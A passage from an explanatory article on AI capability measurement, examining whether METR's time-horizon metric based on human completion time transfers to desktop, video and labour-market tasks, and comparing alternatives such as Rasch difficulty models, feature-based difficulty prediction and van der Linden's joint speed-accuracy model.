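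METR's formula gets the shape of f wrong but still estimates each model's ability well. The estimate depends on the model's results on all the tasks, most of which lie outside the flat stretch, and a straight line is a good enough approximation across the whole set. The error appears only when someone converts ability into minutes, and then only for models whose horizons fall on the flat stretch.

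METR's plot may therefore be a better record of how capable the models are than of how long a task they can complete. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the ability scores directly where the horizons are in doubt, but few people would know how to interpret a score of 2.4. The match also doesn't show that human time is unnecessary, because their model uses human time when estimating difficulty.

### Desktop work, video and other jobs

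METR's cross-domain study in July 2025 tried to calculate horizons on other benchmarks. It fitted h and β to each model's results and excluded a benchmark if more than half the models had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. A model with a 120-minute horizon would have an 80% horizon of less than 3 minutes, so a task's length would be a poor predictor of whether the model could do it.

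Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon h and the slope β. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and calculated only h. This gives every benchmark a horizon, but it can't show whether human time predicts success on these benchmarks, because the calculation assumes that it does.

Human time did not always predict AI success where METR had detailed results. Nguyen and Fithian report that the two had only a low correlation on video-understanding tasks. They cite a similar result from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues' *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI and found that human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of labour-market tasks.

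The contrast with METR's software tasks might arise partly because those tasks are fairly alike, so a longer one mostly involves more of the same kinds of work. Across different occupations, a ten-minute task could be a phone call, a drawing or a calculation. Workers' judgments may also be less consistent than automatic tests, which would weaken any relationship between task length and success rate.

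Desktop work falls in between. In *OSWorld 2.0*, few of the tasks that were quick for people were easy for the models. Human time was more informative for long tasks, because the share the models completed fell towards zero on the longest ones. *OSWorld 2.0* links the models' worst failures to task features such as information the agent has to work out for itself, conflicting records, and conditions that change during the task.

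Agents take more steps on tasks that take people longer, but the number of steps grows more slowly than the human time. The median task takes a person about 2 minutes in the original OSWorld and 1.6 hours in OSWorld 2.0, about 48 times as long. The average number of steps rose from about 30 to 318, roughly 11 times as many. Part of that difference may come from using different agents on the two benchmarks.

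Claude Opus 4.8's scores on the two generations of OSWorld allow a rough comparison with software tasks. It scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original benchmark, and completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. If every task took the median time for its benchmark, METR's formula would give a slope of 0.53 and a horizon of about 16 minutes. The slope is close to the average on METR's tasks, but the horizon is a small fraction of the 12 hours METR estimated for the older Opus 4.6 on software tasks.

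This calculation is crude because it uses a single length for all the tasks in each benchmark, and because OSWorld 2.0 scores a task as complete only if every checkpoint passes. Still, these two factors are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 times. An hour of desktop work was probably much harder for these models than an hour of programming, so evaluators shouldn't compare the difficulty of tasks from the two fields by human time alone.

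### Does an hour of human work mean anything to an agent?

Time horizons also face the conceptual objection that two tasks that each take a person an hour may have nothing else in common, so there is no obvious reason why they should be equally hard for an agent. A person might spend the hour typing, reading, waiting for a program to finish, looking up a command or thinking about a design. An agent may do the typing almost instantly, already know the command and get the design wrong every time. On this view, a good fit on METR's tasks results from how METR chose them and tells us little about other tasks.

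Human time also depends on the person. Someone who wrote a program might fix a bug in it in 20 minutes, while an equally skilled newcomer might first need three hours to understand the code. The same task could therefore get very different difficulty ratings, depending on whose time the evaluator uses.

METR's methods partly address this. It uses people with relevant expertise and doesn't count repetition as length, so an easy task can't qualify as long just because it is repetitive. It also measured how human time relates to success on its tasks. If longer tasks are consistently harder for 26 models, human time is useful for predicting success on similar tasks, even if nobody can fully explain why. METR has also considered letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from its human time, as Nguyen and Fithian do, but its note on modelling assumptions left that for later work.

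ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed that the trend in time horizons depends less on human completion times than any single horizon does. But it covered only software tasks, and it doesn't show that an hour of human time represents the same difficulty in another field.

Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for using human time, or any other outside measure, as a scale of ability:

- The tasks represent the work that people care about.
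- One number for difficulty and one for ability are enough to predict success.
- The outside measure has the same meaning for every task, and someone has measured it well.
- It predicts which tasks the agents can do.
- The same increase means about the same thing anywhere on the scale.

They test only the last two and assume the first three. The conceptual objection is mostly about the third assumption, so their results can't settle it. The results do limit how much the objection matters for METR's software tasks, where human time predicts success well regardless of what it means. The objection is stronger for the open-ended tasks, where there is much less evidence.

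### Rating difficulty from agents' results or task features

An evaluator who doesn't trust human time as a measure of difficulty can use the Rasch model to infer difficulty from agents' results alone. When many agents attempt the same tasks, the model assigns high difficulty to the tasks that only strong agents complete. It would correctly rate the robot's cluttered task as harder than its long drive if other robots also struggle with clutter.

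The Epoch Capabilities Index does something similar on a larger scale. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, it combines many benchmarks into one measure of AI progress without tying that measure to an outside unit. The index can therefore include benchmarks for which nobody has timed people, but it is harder to interpret.

The main weakness of this approach is that it can't rank tasks that no agent completes, which is where human time is most useful.

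A third approach predicts difficulty from features of the task. The evaluator estimates the difficulty of some tasks from agents' results, finds which features are associated with high difficulty, and uses those features to rate new tasks. The aim is to rate the new tasks without running trials (rollouts) on them, as the title of Krsteski and Meyer's *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* describes. Nguyen and Fithian's model is a simple case that uses only two features, human time and task family. An evaluator could add others, such as the number of applications involved or whether the task's conditions change while the agent works.

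Nguyen and Fithian suggest that the best feature for robots may be something other than human time. For the fetching robot, the evaluator might use the distance to the object, the number of obstacles and the width of the gap the arm must fit through. With enough tasks, the results might show that clutter affects success but distance hardly does. If the next robot has a better gripper, the gap's width may stop mattering, and the evaluator will have to refit the model.

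### Separate ratings for difficulty and time

In 2007, Wim van der Linden proposed a model for computer-based educational tests that estimates a question's difficulty separately from the time it demands. These tests record both whether each answer is correct and how long it took. The model gives each question one parameter for difficulty and another for time demand, and each person one for ability and another for speed.

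In a simplified form, the model adds an equation for time to the Rasch model. For person j and question i,

P(correct) = σ(θⱼ − bᵢ),

ln(time) = λᵢ − τⱼ + random variation,

where θ is ability, b is difficulty, λ is time demand and τ is speed. Van der Linden's full version also allows for guessing and for questions that distinguish between people more or less sharply. A second level of the model estimates how ability and speed are related across people, and how difficulty and time demand are related across questions.

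The four robot tasks show why it is useful to separate time demand from difficulty. If the fetching robot's speed is set at zero, the time demand is ln 20 = 3.0 for A and C and ln 120 = 4.8 for B. A robot that works twice as fast has a speed of ln 2 = 0.69 and takes half as long on every task. C has a much higher difficulty than A or B, which the robot always completes. B therefore takes longer than C but is easier, and the two measures can record this without ranking the tasks by a single number.

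The second level of van der Linden's model estimates how difficulty and time demand are related, whereas METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI follows exactly from how long it takes a person. An evaluator could adapt the model to estimate time demand from people and difficulty from agents, then measure how closely the two are related in each field. The relationship would probably be strong for METR's software tasks and weak for video. Nguyen and Fithian's function f applies the same idea but uses the human times as given.

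The model would need some changes to handle agents' own times. It assumes that each person works at a constant speed throughout the test, but an agent may slow down as its context fills up or hurry when its budget is running out. It also assumes that, once ability and speed are known, the time taken on a question gives no further information about whether the answer is right. This second assumption is false for the fetching robot, because every success at C takes 20 seconds and every failure takes 300.

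Unlike a wrong answer on a test, a trial that reaches the timeout has no completion time, so the evaluator would have to treat its time as censored. C and D would still get identical ratings if the evaluator gave all the layouts of a task the same difficulty. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to treat each layout as a separate item and run several trials on it.
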